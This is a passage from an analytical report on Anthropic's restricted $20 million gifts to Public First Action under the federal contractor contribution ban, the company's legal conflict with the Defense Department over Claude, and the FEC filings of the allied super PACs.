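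Anthropic could instead have given the money to a 501(c)(4) with instructions to pass it to a super PAC, a practice called earmarking. This would have kept the company's name out of the super PAC's reports, but the ban covers indirect contributions as well as direct ones. Before Anthropic's gift, Craig Holman, who lobbies on campaign finance for Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that earmarking of this kind would break the law and that regulators could act on it.

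Earmarking could also break a second rule, which forbids making a contribution in another person's name. The usual case is an employer who gives workers money to donate as if it were their own. Here the super PAC would report the nonprofit as the donor when the money was the contractor's. The FEC (2025) lists a $325,000 penalty against PacMar Technologies, formerly Navatek, in February 2025 for using federal contractor funds to make contributions in the name of another. That is more than twice the record fine in the table. A company that had disguised its gift would also struggle to claim, as Marathon did, that it had made an innocent mistake. But the violation would be much harder to discover, because investigators would need an email, an agreement or a witness to show that the instruction existed.

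The law is least clear on an unconditional gift to the 501(c)(4). The company could say it was supporting the nonprofit's general work and had no election in mind. If the nonprofit then sent some of the money to a super PAC, the FEC would have to decide whether the company had intended that. The Examiner's article was mainly a warning that Anthropic could use this route.

Holman thought the FEC would probably do nothing about it. He told the Examiner that the agency tends to "look the other way" at indirect violations, and that none of his many complaints about indirect contractor money had led to enforcement. The article cited Koch Industries, whose subsidiary Georgia-Pacific held federal contracts to supply toilet paper in 2011 and 2012. By the Examiner's account, Koch put $274 million through dark money groups in that election cycle. Two of the groups later paid $190,000 in fines for failing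 to report their election activity properly, not for taking a contractor's money.

So a contractor could probably have made an unconditional gift without being punished. There would still have been a reasonable case against it, because the three super PACs allied with Public First Action existed to back candidates, and the nonprofit sent them at least $5.5 million. After the Examiner's questions, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action could easily have claimed ignorance.

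Finally, the company could give to the 501(c)(4) on the condition that the money not be used for elections, as Anthropic says it did. If the condition is real and the nonprofit keeps to it, the money is not meant to influence a federal election and so falls outside the FEC's reading of the ban. This is by far the safest of the four options. Some risk remains because issue ads that praise or criticise politicians can closely resemble election ads, and because the nonprofit must be able to show that other donors' money paid for its transfers to super PACs.

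Even a restricted gift can help with elections indirectly. If Anthropic's $20 million pays for polls and public education, Public First Action can save its other money for campaigns. Tax rules also cap the group's election work at a share of its total spending, so each restricted dollar it spends on education lets it spend almost one more unrestricted dollar on elections. However, the FEC looks at the purpose of the contractor's own gift, and none of the fines described above depended on money that a gift had freed up.

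This assumes that the condition existed when Anthropic made the gift. If the company added it later, the gift was unconditional at first, and adding the condition might not have fixed the problem. Suffolk and Hamilton both had to pay penalties even though they got their money back.

### A regulator that could not act

The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to take enforcement action. It lost its quorum on 30 April 2025 and still lacked one on 6 April 2026, when it filed a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) in a federal court in Washington. Irwin's article appeared the following week. In October CBS News (2026) reported, in *Weeks before Election Day...*, that the agency was down to two members.

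The FEC still lacked a quorum at the midterms, so it could not have punished anyone over Anthropic's gift between February and the election. Its enforcement backlog had grown from 154 cases to 307 in a year, according to a CBS count cited in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026). On 7 December, the Senate was expected to vote that evening on two nominees whose confirmation would restore the quorum, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

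The ban still mattered because campaign finance law stays in force without a quorum and the FEC can enforce it once the quorum returns, as Garrett (2025) explains for the Congressional Research Service. Civil penalties must be sought within five years, which for a violation in February 2026 means by early 2031. The Justice Department can also bring criminal cases without the FEC, which is a concern for a company in conflict with the administration.

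The lack of a quorum may even have made caution more attractive. A donor unsure about the law can normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion, as Colbert did, but in February 2026 the FEC could not issue one. Anthropic therefore had no way to get an official answer on whether an unconditional gift to Public First Action would be legal.

No complaint to the FEC about Anthropic's gift appears to be publicly known. Someone may still have filed one, since the agency keeps open cases confidential, but watchdogs usually publicise their complaints. The Campaign Legal Center, which was behind the Suffolk, Hamilton and Marathon cases, did file a complaint about AI money in 2026, against two super PACs in the rival Leading the Future network. Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg that it accused the two, Think Big and American Mission, of hiding who received their money. According to the complaint,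 they had sent more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. The accusation doesn't involve contractors, but it shows that a watchdog familiar with the ban was paying attention to AI super PACs.

### Perplexity's gift to Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future also has a contractor among its donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists a $100,000 corporate donation from Perplexity. Transformer described Perplexity as a government contractor that is not allowed to spend on elections, and reported that the money came through "a technically separate entity, Perplex AI".

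In November 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced that they could get Perplexity's software for 25 cents per agency over 18 months. The GSA described this as a direct contract with the company. The low price probably doesn't take Perplexity outside the ban, since the ban has no minimum contract value and Marathon paid a fine over a contract that hardly mattered to it. The timing might help Perplexity, because it was already listed as a backer of Leading the Future in August 2025. If it gave the money before the contract negotiations or any request for proposals, this contract did not yet bring it under the ban.

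Otherwise its natural defence is the Chevron decision. For that defence to work, Perplex AI would need to be a separate company with enough money of its own to make the gift. If it passed on money from the contractor, the defence would be weak. It isn't clear from the public reports which of these happened, and nobody has shown that Perplexity broke the law.

Perplexity's $100,000 can pay for election ads, but whether the contribution is legal depends on how the company is organised. Anthropic gave 200 times as much in its own name and ruled out spending it on elections. It might have been able to do what Perplexity did, but only if it had an affiliate with enough independent income to give $20 million. Without knowing whether such an affiliate existed, one can't infer much from Anthropic not using one.

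### What the law suggests about Anthropic's motive

The contractor ban was reason enough for Anthropic to restrict the gift. The FEC was unlikely to punish an unrestricted gift, but a careful lawyer would still have recommended the restriction because the Examiner had already publicised the problem and the FEC could not give advice. The restriction also left Anthropic's executives and employees free to support the super PACs with their own money.

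None of this proves that the ban was the reason for the restriction. Anthropic did not explain the restriction in April or July. It could also have wanted to avoid looking like a company that buys elections, or to stay on good terms with politicians whom Public First Action's super PACs might oppose. Anthropic mentioned the restriction only when Transformer asked about the ban, which suggests a connection, but a company would mention the restriction in reply to that question whatever its original purpose.

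The wider wording in Anthropic's July post also excludes state and local elections, which the federal ban does not cover. This is weaker evidence of another motive than it first appears, because many states and cities have their own laws against political contributions by contractors, as Norton and Jacobs point out. A company that sells to those governments, or hopes to, would have a legal reason to exclude their elections as well.

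A broad condition also protects against mistakes by the recipient. The Washington Examiner reports that r4 Technologies, a federal contractor, gave money to the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association for state and local work. According to the company, the association put the money into an account that it could use for federal elections, and had to move it after the error was discovered. A donor that excludes all elections does not have to rely on the recipient to keep state and federal campaign money separate.

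The ban applies only while a company holds or is seeking federal contracts. Anthropic's motive would therefore be easier to judge if the company had kept the restriction when it was no longer a contractor and had no prospect of becoming one again.

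## Anthropic's government contracts and its conflict with the Trump administration

Anthropic was a federal contractor when it announced its first gift on 12 February 2026, and it probably still was when it announced the second on 21 July. In between, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Defense Department declared it a risk to national security. Anthropic sued, and the court records give a dated account of its relations with the government that can be used to check each explanation of the restriction.

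### What Anthropic supplied

Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with the data company Palantir, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). This partnership alone might not have subjected Anthropic to the contractor ban, which covers only direct federal contracts.

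A direct agreement followed in July 2025, when the Defense Department's AI office awarded Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic described the award as a "prototype other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that this is a binding agreement to fund research and prototypes, exempt from some of the regulations that govern traditional contracts. The AI office itself announced "contract awards" (CDAO, 2025). A lawyer could perhaps still argue that such an agreement is not a "contract" and so does not trigger the contractor ban, but a company would take a considerable risk by relying on that distinction for a $20 million gift.

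In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Anthropic also seems to have worked for the Energy Department, whose nuclear security agency sent it stop-work orders in early March 2026.

Anthropic had also been negotiating with the Defense Department since the autumn of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The ban therefore applied to the company on 12 February because of both the agreements it held and the one it was seeking.

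### The dispute before the gift

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already strained. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused the company of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Defense Department was over what the military could do with Claude.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. The department worked under that policy for about a year, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In the GenAI.mil talks, however, the department insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that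 existing law did not account for what AI could do with large amounts of information about Americans.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the exchanges in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the department, traded emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Amodei's email of 15 January was deferential and presented Anthropic's limits as a judgment about how its models behave, not about how the military should run its operations.

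Both sides also argued in public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. News reports quoted Hegseth as rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On 12 February, the day Anthropic announced its gift, Amodei gave the New York Times an interview on the same topic.

When Anthropic made the gift, it was openly disagreeing with its largest known government customer. Nothing in the record suggests that it expected to lose all its federal business. Judge Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the government's records from before the dispute became public, and the first threat she describes came on 24 February.

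### The orders to stop using Claude

At a meeting that day, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of the model. If it refused, the department would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

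The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told all agencies to stop using its technology immediately, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using it within about a week.

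The main statute Judge Lin considered defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had never applied the label to an American company before. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's letters later that day.

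The money at stake was far more than the $20 million gift. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by billions of dollars.

Judge Lin quotes Trump, Hegseth and Michael complaining about Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and its ideology, but not about the donation. In an internal memo that The Information published, however, Amodei told employees that the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. This was one side's view, written in the hours after Anthropic lost the department as a customer.

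### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the designation relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. The case before Judge Lin in California covered the Defense Department's own supply chain law and the orders of 27 February. The other, filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, covered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

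Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, because the law was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The government had first suggested that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government didn't contest this. The government then argued that a company it could not trust might tamper with a future version before delivery.

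The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the court declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September a panel ruled 2–1 for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk the law covered. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

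The two rulings can both stand because they cover different actions. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the Defense Department free to exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law. Judge Lin's ruling concerns the other designation and Trump's order to the rest of the government. Neither court required any agency to buy Claude, and Anthropic had not asked for that.

Relations were better outside the Defense Department's leadership. Anthropic briefed several agencies on its new Mythos model before releasing it to selected users in April. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model, and the company called the talks "productive and constructive". News reports cited in the case said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Judge Lin thought these dealings were hard to reconcile with a real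 fear that Anthropic was a saboteur.

### Was Anthropic still a contractor in April and July?

The records conflict on whether the contracts were cancelled. The D.C. Circuit wrote on 8 April that the department "has canceled its contracts with Anthropic". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed two weeks later, also states that Hegseth had cancelled the $200 million agreement. But the government later argued before Judge Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. Judge Lin did not dispute this and said her injunction was the reason.

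Anthropic needed to show that the designation had already harmed it, while the government wanted to show that the harm was small. Both statements could be true if the department cancelled its own agreement and civilian agencies kept theirs, but the rulings do not settle the point. The government made its argument in a brief that cited news from June and came before the court's hearing, which Lawfare dates to 30 July. So around the time of the second gift, the government was arguing that Anthropic still had federal contracts.

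| Date in 2026 | Defense Department agreement | GSA agreement | Other possible grounds for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | In force | In force | Negotiations over GenAI.mil |
| Mid-April | Cancelled, according to Anthropic and the D.C. Circuit | Unclear; GSA suspended Claude in February, but an injunction blocked Trump's order | Phase-out work; talks about Mythos |
| 21 July | Disputed; the government argued that federal contracts had not ended | Unclear | Phase-out work; contacts with agencies about Mythos |

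Even a cancellation might not have allowed Anthropic to give election money, because Hegseth had ordered it to keep serving the department for up to six months. The department had also given its offices 180 days, until early September, to remove Claude. If Anthropic was still providing services under an agreement with the government on 21 July, it was still a contractor.

The ban should not apply to a company merely because it is suing over how it lost its contracts, since such a suit does not seek a new one. But a settlement could easily include new terms for selling to the government, and talks about those terms would probably count as negotiations. If a court ruled that the government had ended a contract unlawfully, and the company had given money to a super PAC between the termination and the ruling, the FEC might have to decide the harder question of whether the company had been a contractor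 all along.

It is also unclear whether the ban covered the Mythos talks. The ban applies only to contracts paid for with money from Congress, and giving an agency free access to a model need not involve one. Anthropic told the court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". If any of the talks turned to paid use, however, the ban would have applied from that point. A lawyer advising Anthropic in April or July would have had trouble identifying a day when the company was clearly free to fund election work.

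So Anthropic never had to decide whether to keep the restriction when it neither had nor wanted government contracts, a decision that would best reveal its motive.

### Three explanations of the restriction

If Anthropic restricted the gift to obey the contractor ban, one would expect that it was a contractor in February, that it excluded at least federal elections, and that it kept the restriction for as long as it might be a contractor. The evidence fits all three expectations if the restriction existed from the start. A cautious lawyer could have recommended even the wider July wording.

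The conflict made it more important for Anthropic to comply with campaign finance law. In its brief, Anthropic listed the ordinary ways the government can stop dealing with a supplier, including refusing contracts to a company with unsatisfactory "integrity and business ethics". From late February the administration was looking for grounds to exclude Anthropic, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate with the phase-out. An illegal campaign contribution could have given officials a much more conventional reason to act than the one they used. Anthropic could not have known in February how useful the restriction would become, but it already had good reason to be careful because it had $200 million at stake in one agreement.

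A second explanation is that Anthropic wanted to avoid a partisan fight with an administration that controlled its government contracts. The restriction could have helped by letting the company argue for AI safeguards without paying for campaigns against the president's allies, and Public First Action worked with both Republicans and Democrats. The dispute with the Defense Department had already been running for months, so Anthropic could have worried about its standing without foreseeing the events of 27 February.

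But a company trying to reassure the White House would presumably have made the restriction public. Anthropic let mistaken reports stand for two months, even after Trump called it a radical left company. Perhaps it told officials privately, or did not want to weaken Public First Action by announcing that the group had less campaign money than people thought.

The gift was unlikely to please the administration, because Public First Action was defending the state AI laws that Trump's executive order had targeted. Two weeks later, Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand although it knew that the refusal could cost it far more than $20 million. This makes fear of the administration less convincing as the main reason for the restriction. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was indifferent to politics, since a company can hold firm on two principles and still avoid needless quarrels elsewhere.

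Finally, Anthropic may have preferred policy work to campaigns. Its first announcement dealt almost entirely with policy, and its brief describes a history of supporting state and federal legislation. This would explain the broad July wording more easily than the federal ban does. But a donor that wanted nothing to do with campaigns could have given to a research institute, or to a lobbying group without three allied super PACs. Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC in April, which would be an odd step for a company that disliked election spending in general.

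These explanations can overlap, and the first is the best supported. The contractor ban was reason enough for Anthropic to restrict the gift when it made it, whatever it thought of campaigns or Trump. The other two reasons may have influenced how broad it made the restriction.

This conclusion depends on the restriction dating from February. If it did, it cannot have been a response to the orders of 27 February or to the supply chain designation. If Anthropic added it in March or April, those events are a plausible cause, because the company would have been protecting itself from a government already hostile to it. Neither side appears to have submitted the gift agreement to the court, so the court records do not establish the date.

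### Why the disclosure came in April

The April disclosure needs a separate explanation because Anthropic's circumstances had changed by then. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation on 8 April. Anthropic's brief, due on 22 April, described the company as a "trusted national-security partner" that the government had no reason to fear. The spokesperson's statement to Transformer appeared between those dates, in the same week as Amodei's White House meeting.

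A story suggesting that Anthropic had broken the law on contractors' political gifts, or that it was spending $20 million to influence control of Congress, would have come at a bad time for the company. The restriction addressed both concerns. But Anthropic didn't choose when to disclose it, because it was answering a question from Transformer. If Anthropic had wanted to use the disclosure to improve relations with the White House, it could have issued its own statement instead of replying to a small specialist publication.

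By July Anthropic was itself publicising the restriction. When it announced the second gift, the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled, and Judge Lin's hearing was nine days away. Two of the three appeals judges had seemed sceptical of Anthropic's case at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company therefore had more reason than in February to make clear that it was not funding campaigns. A simpler explanation is that, after Transformer's report, reporters knew about the first restriction and would have asked whether the new money carried one too.

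## Who funded the super PACs, according to their filings

Anthropic's restriction meant that other donors had to pay for the network's election ads. By 30 September 2026, the three super PACs had reported receiving about $29.7 million, excluding transfers among themselves. Roughly $24.3 million came from Public First Action, which does not name its donors. Most of the rest came from individuals named in the filings, and the two largest of those gifts were from Anthropic's chief executive and an Anthropic employee.

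### What the filings show, and when

Super PACs report their spending much faster than their income. On 10 June, for instance, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported paying Bryson Gillette $421,789 for digital and television advertising in support of Alex Bores, but the report did not show who had provided the money. The committee also filed some of these spending reports late. An FEC analyst asked about them in July, and the committee promised tighter procedures in its *Response to Request for Additional Information*.

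Super PACs name their donors only in their scheduled reports. For committees that file quarterly, gifts from April to June become public in mid-July, and gifts from July to September in mid-October. The FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)* (2026) sets two more deadlines around the election, 22 October for activity from 1 to 14 October and 3 December for activity from 15 October to 23 November. Someone who gave a super PAC $1 million on 15 October could therefore stay anonymous until a month after the vote.

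Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists a $1 million gift from Dario Amodei on 4 May and large gifts from several Anthropic employees in the second week of June. The report reached the FEC on 15 July, too late for voters in New York's late-June primary to learn some donors' names.

Gifts made after 30 September probably don't change the overall picture. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) reports $18.5 million in independent expenditures by that committee as of 1 December, and its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) reports $7.9 million for the Republican committee. The third super PAC, Public First, bought no ads. The network had therefore received more by the end of September than it had spent on ads by the start of December.

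When the donor is a 501(c)(4), even the later reports do not list the people who funded it. Public First Action itself files with the FEC, but the FEC's *Public First Action Inc* page classes it as a filer of electioneering communications, which are broadcast, cable or satellite ads that identify a federal candidate shortly before an election. Unlike a super PAC, a nonprofit with this status does not have to file regular reports of all its income.

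### Where the $29.7 million came from

Public First Action's first transfer was $50,000 to Defending Our Values PAC on 24 December 2025, which was visible when Irwin's article appeared. By 16 April, its transfers totaled about $8.5 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC then received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter, when the PAC was spending heavily on Bores. About $6 million more reached the two party-focused super PACs between early June and the end of September.

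*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a summary published the day before the election, lists the nonprofit's transfers as $1 million to Public First, $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values.

The three super PACs' reported totals add up to about $34.1 million, but that sum counts $4.34 million twice. Public First received $4.91 million and sent $4.34 million of it to its two sister committees, which also reported receiving it. The table counts that money only once.

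| Receipts to 30 September 2026, in $ millions | Public First | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Public First Action | 1.00 | 15.40 | 7.94 | 24.34 |
| From individuals | 3.91 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 4.31 |
| Other receipts | 0 | 1.06 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| **Total without sister transfers** | **4.91** | **16.70** | **8.11** | **29.72** |
| Transfers from Public First | 0 | 4.04 | 0.30 | 4.34 |
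| Total as reported | 4.91 | 20.74 | 8.41 | 34.06 |

The $1.06 million of other receipts at Jobs and Democracy PAC is its total receipts minus the contributions from its listed donors. At least part of it was probably not new money. The committee told the FEC that a vendor had fully refunded a digital ad purchase. It also received some donated production work, which involves no cash. Both count as receipts. Without them, Public First Action's share of the network's money would be slightly higher than the 82% in the table.

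The super PACs never held much money for long. At the end of March they had less than $3 million between them, while Leading the Future had about $51 million, according to Axios. At the end of June they had about $2.1 million, and Leading the Future had $31.5 million. Public First Action evidently kept its reserves in the nonprofit and sent money to the super PACs as they needed it. A politician wondering whether the network could afford to defend an ally therefore had to rely on what Brad Carson said about Public First Action's balance, whereas Leading the Future's was public.

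### Why the trackers disagree

Several websites that compile running totals from FEC data give very different figures for the same super PACs. One page on Citation Needed shows the Public First network raising $12.9 million and spending $23.3 million, while the site's *Networks* page shows $9.2 million raised and $20.8 million spent. A network could not spend that much more than it raised without borrowing heavily, so the figures for money raised must be too low.

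The larger of the two totals correctly excludes transfers between sister committees, but it also seems to omit about $15.8 million from Public First Action, most of it sent to Jobs and Democracy PAC from April onwards. Adding that amount gives $28.7 million, which matches the total from the donors listed in Transformer's tracker.

Unusual bookkeeping may have contributed to the error. The FEC's form has one line for contributions and another for "other" receipts, with dividends and interest as its examples. Leading the Future used the second line for $210,579 of bank interest. Public First used it for the nonprofit's $1 million, and Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists nearly $4.9 million there. Software that adds up only contributions would miss these sums, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Citation Needed counts some of the money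 reported on that line. The committees also wrote the nonprofit's name both with and without "Inc", and most of the missing transfers were filed under the longer name.

Transformer's tracker has fewer gaps. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, it collects new FEC data every six hours and replaces old reports when a committee amends them. But it still lists Public First Action as two donors because of a spelling difference. Its page for Public First shows only one transfer to a sister committee, the $2 million sent on 12 June, although Public First's report lists three others in that quarter alone.

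Citation Needed's tracker *Beneficiaries* credits Jobs and Democracy PAC with $15,398,985 from the AI industry. This is almost exactly what the committee received from Public First Action, so the site appears to count the nonprofit as an industry source. But if the nonprofit kept to the restriction, none of that money was Anthropic's. Some of it may have come from other people or companies in the industry, but no filing shows that.

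Citation Needed also lists "Anthropic PBC" among the network's top donors, with $3.15 million. That figure is the sum of personal gifts to Public First from Amodei and five employees, grouped under the employer they wrote on the form.

### Gifts from Anthropic's people

The contractor ban does not cover personal donations by a contractor's executives and staff, and those at Anthropic gave a lot. The largest named donors to the three super PACs were as follows.

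| Donor | Employer | Total to the three super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | About $1 million |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1 million |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
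| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |

People at Anthropic gave about $3.4 million in total, including $5,000 from Adam Jermyn, a research scientist at the company. That is more than three-quarters of the money from individuals but only about 11% of the network's total. Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee, also gave $5,000, even though OpenAI's president was funding the other side.

Public First held so little cash that some of these gifts can be traced through its report. It began April with $446,000, and its only sizeable receipt before June was $1 million from Amodei. By 3 June it had sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so at least $850,000 of that must have come from Amodei. From 8 to 11 June, Leike, Lofgren, Joseph, Kravec and Woolverton gave a total of $2.4 million. On 12 June Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, nearly all of which must have come from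 those five gifts.

Judging by the timing, the donors seem to have been responding to an appeal for money before the New York primary, though the report doesn't give their reasons. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about four-fifths of its ad money on Bores, so personal money from Anthropic's chief executive and staff very probably helped pay for the Bores ads, even though the company's gift could not. Articles that called those ads "Anthropic-backed" in February had less evidence. Even at the end of March, the only Anthropic employees among the super PACs' donors were Leike and Lofgren, and they had given far less than they would in June.

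In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) lists Amodei among the super PACs' donors and separately notes the condition on Anthropic's gifts.

Anthropic's employees can also give through AnthroPAC, a traditional PAC that, unlike a super PAC, can give money directly to candidates. Each employee may contribute up to $5,000 a year. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* also mentions a limit of $5,000 per candidate, which is probably the separate cap on what the committee can give. Two hundred employees would have to give the maximum for a year to match Amodei's single gift to Public First.

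AnthroPAC, however, gives Anthropic more influence over which candidates benefit than a gift to Public First, whose leaders choose the candidates. According to the Washington Examiner, a bipartisan board oversees AnthroPAC, which plans to support House and Senate candidates who share the company's interests in AI policy. Anthropic's treasurer signed the committee's registration. The company kept its corporate gift out of elections, but it set up a small, fully disclosed way for its employees' money to reach candidates.

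### The donors nobody has named

On 23 April, a week after the first-quarter reports came out, Transformer inferred from the restriction that at least $5.5 million of the super PACs' money had come from unnamed donors other than Anthropic. The same reasoning applies to all $24.3 million that the nonprofit had sent them by the end of September.

The argument holds only if Public First Action kept to the restriction. The filings can't confirm this, because Anthropic's gifts were big enough to have covered the transfers. The first gift was more than three times the February total, and the two together exceed everything the nonprofit had sent by September. Dollars in a bank account are interchangeable, so the useful question is whether the nonprofit always had enough unrestricted money to pay for its election work, rather than which dollars went to a super PAC.

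Public First Action very likely had enough other money to cover what it sent to the super PACs, if its leaders' figures are roughly right. By Carson's account, it had at least $30 million in April besides Anthropic's gift, several times what it had sent them by then. It also had at least a little money before Anthropic announced the gift, since it made the $50,000 transfer seven weeks earlier. An auditor with access to its accounts could check this quickly by comparing its unrestricted income with its election spending on each date, but nobody outside the organisation appears to have done so.

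Transformer went slightly too far in writing that the donors had "declined to expose their identity". It was Public First Action that refused to name them, as a matter of general policy. Some of the donors may have been willing to give openly, and some, such as Anthropic employees, may even have also given to the super PACs under their own names. The filings are equally consistent with the $24.3 million coming from a handful of very rich people and with it coming from hundreds of smaller donors.

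Transformer's main complaint was that the secrecy was inconsistent. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues and wants AI companies to disclose more about their models. Its named donors also come largely from the effective altruism and AI safety communities, which generally value openness. Transformer added that Public First Action was then the only AI-focused nonprofit of its kind sending money to super PACs. Build American AI, on the industry's side, and Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, also kept their donors private but did not send money to super PACs. Transformer expected Innovation Council Action to start a super PAC as well.

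Transformer conceded that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. Disclosure by AI companies is meant to help the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while disclosure of campaign money is meant to prevent corruption and show voters who is trying to persuade them. A group can care more about the first than the second without contradicting itself, especially if it thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. But Public First Action also accuses its opponents of trying to buy the election, and its spokesperson repeated the accusation in the statement to Transformer. Because that accusation is about campaign money, it is fair to ask the group about its own funding.

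Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The largest party-aligned super PACs use the same arrangement. *The Shell Game Donors Use to Hide Their Identities* (Shaw, 2026) found that three super PACs close to congressional leaders received about $44 million through affiliated nonprofits in the first quarter of 2026. Some people call this "gray money", because the super PAC discloses a donor but reveals little by doing so.

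The Public First network relies on the practice much more than those committees do. The Democrats' Senate Majority PAC received 44% of its first-quarter money through its nonprofit, the Republicans' Congressional Leadership Fund nearly 20%, and the Senate Leadership Fund about 16%. The Public First network's share was about 82% over the period to September. Cohen's reply is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the arrangement is improper or strange, but it doesn't address the inconsistency.

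Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave to the super PACs openly. Other people who work at AI companies might hesitate to fund a campaign against their employer's political allies if their names became public. That would have been a better defence for Public First Action to offer, but the group has not given it as its reason.

### The totals Public First Action claims

The only figures for Public First Action's total fundraising are Carson's, of nearly $50 million in February, and the group's own, of more than $80 million at the end of June. No FEC filing confirms either. The super PACs' reports do show that the group sent them $24.3 million, and Anthropic has announced $40 million in contributions to the group. If the group honoured the restriction, it must have raised at least $64.3 million by the end of September, which makes the June figure more plausible but doesn't prove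 it.

The claim that $20 million arrived in the last ten days of June is harder to check. Public First's report covers those days and lists a single gift, Jermyn's $5,000. The other two super PACs received less than $400,000 from named individuals in the whole period to September. If the money did arrive then, nearly all of it must have gone to the nonprofit, where the public can't see it. The announcement doesn't explain how the group counted, so the figure may also include pledges. The nonprofit's annual tax return should eventually show its total income, though not the donors' names.

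Leading the Future has also announced more money than its filings showed at the time. In April it claimed $125 million, some of which may have been promised but not yet paid. By early November, according to Koltai, FEC records showed the full amount, which came from Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Readers can eventually check a super PAC's claims against a public list, but Public First Action's structure allows it to keep most of its income off any such list.

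### What Leading the Future discloses

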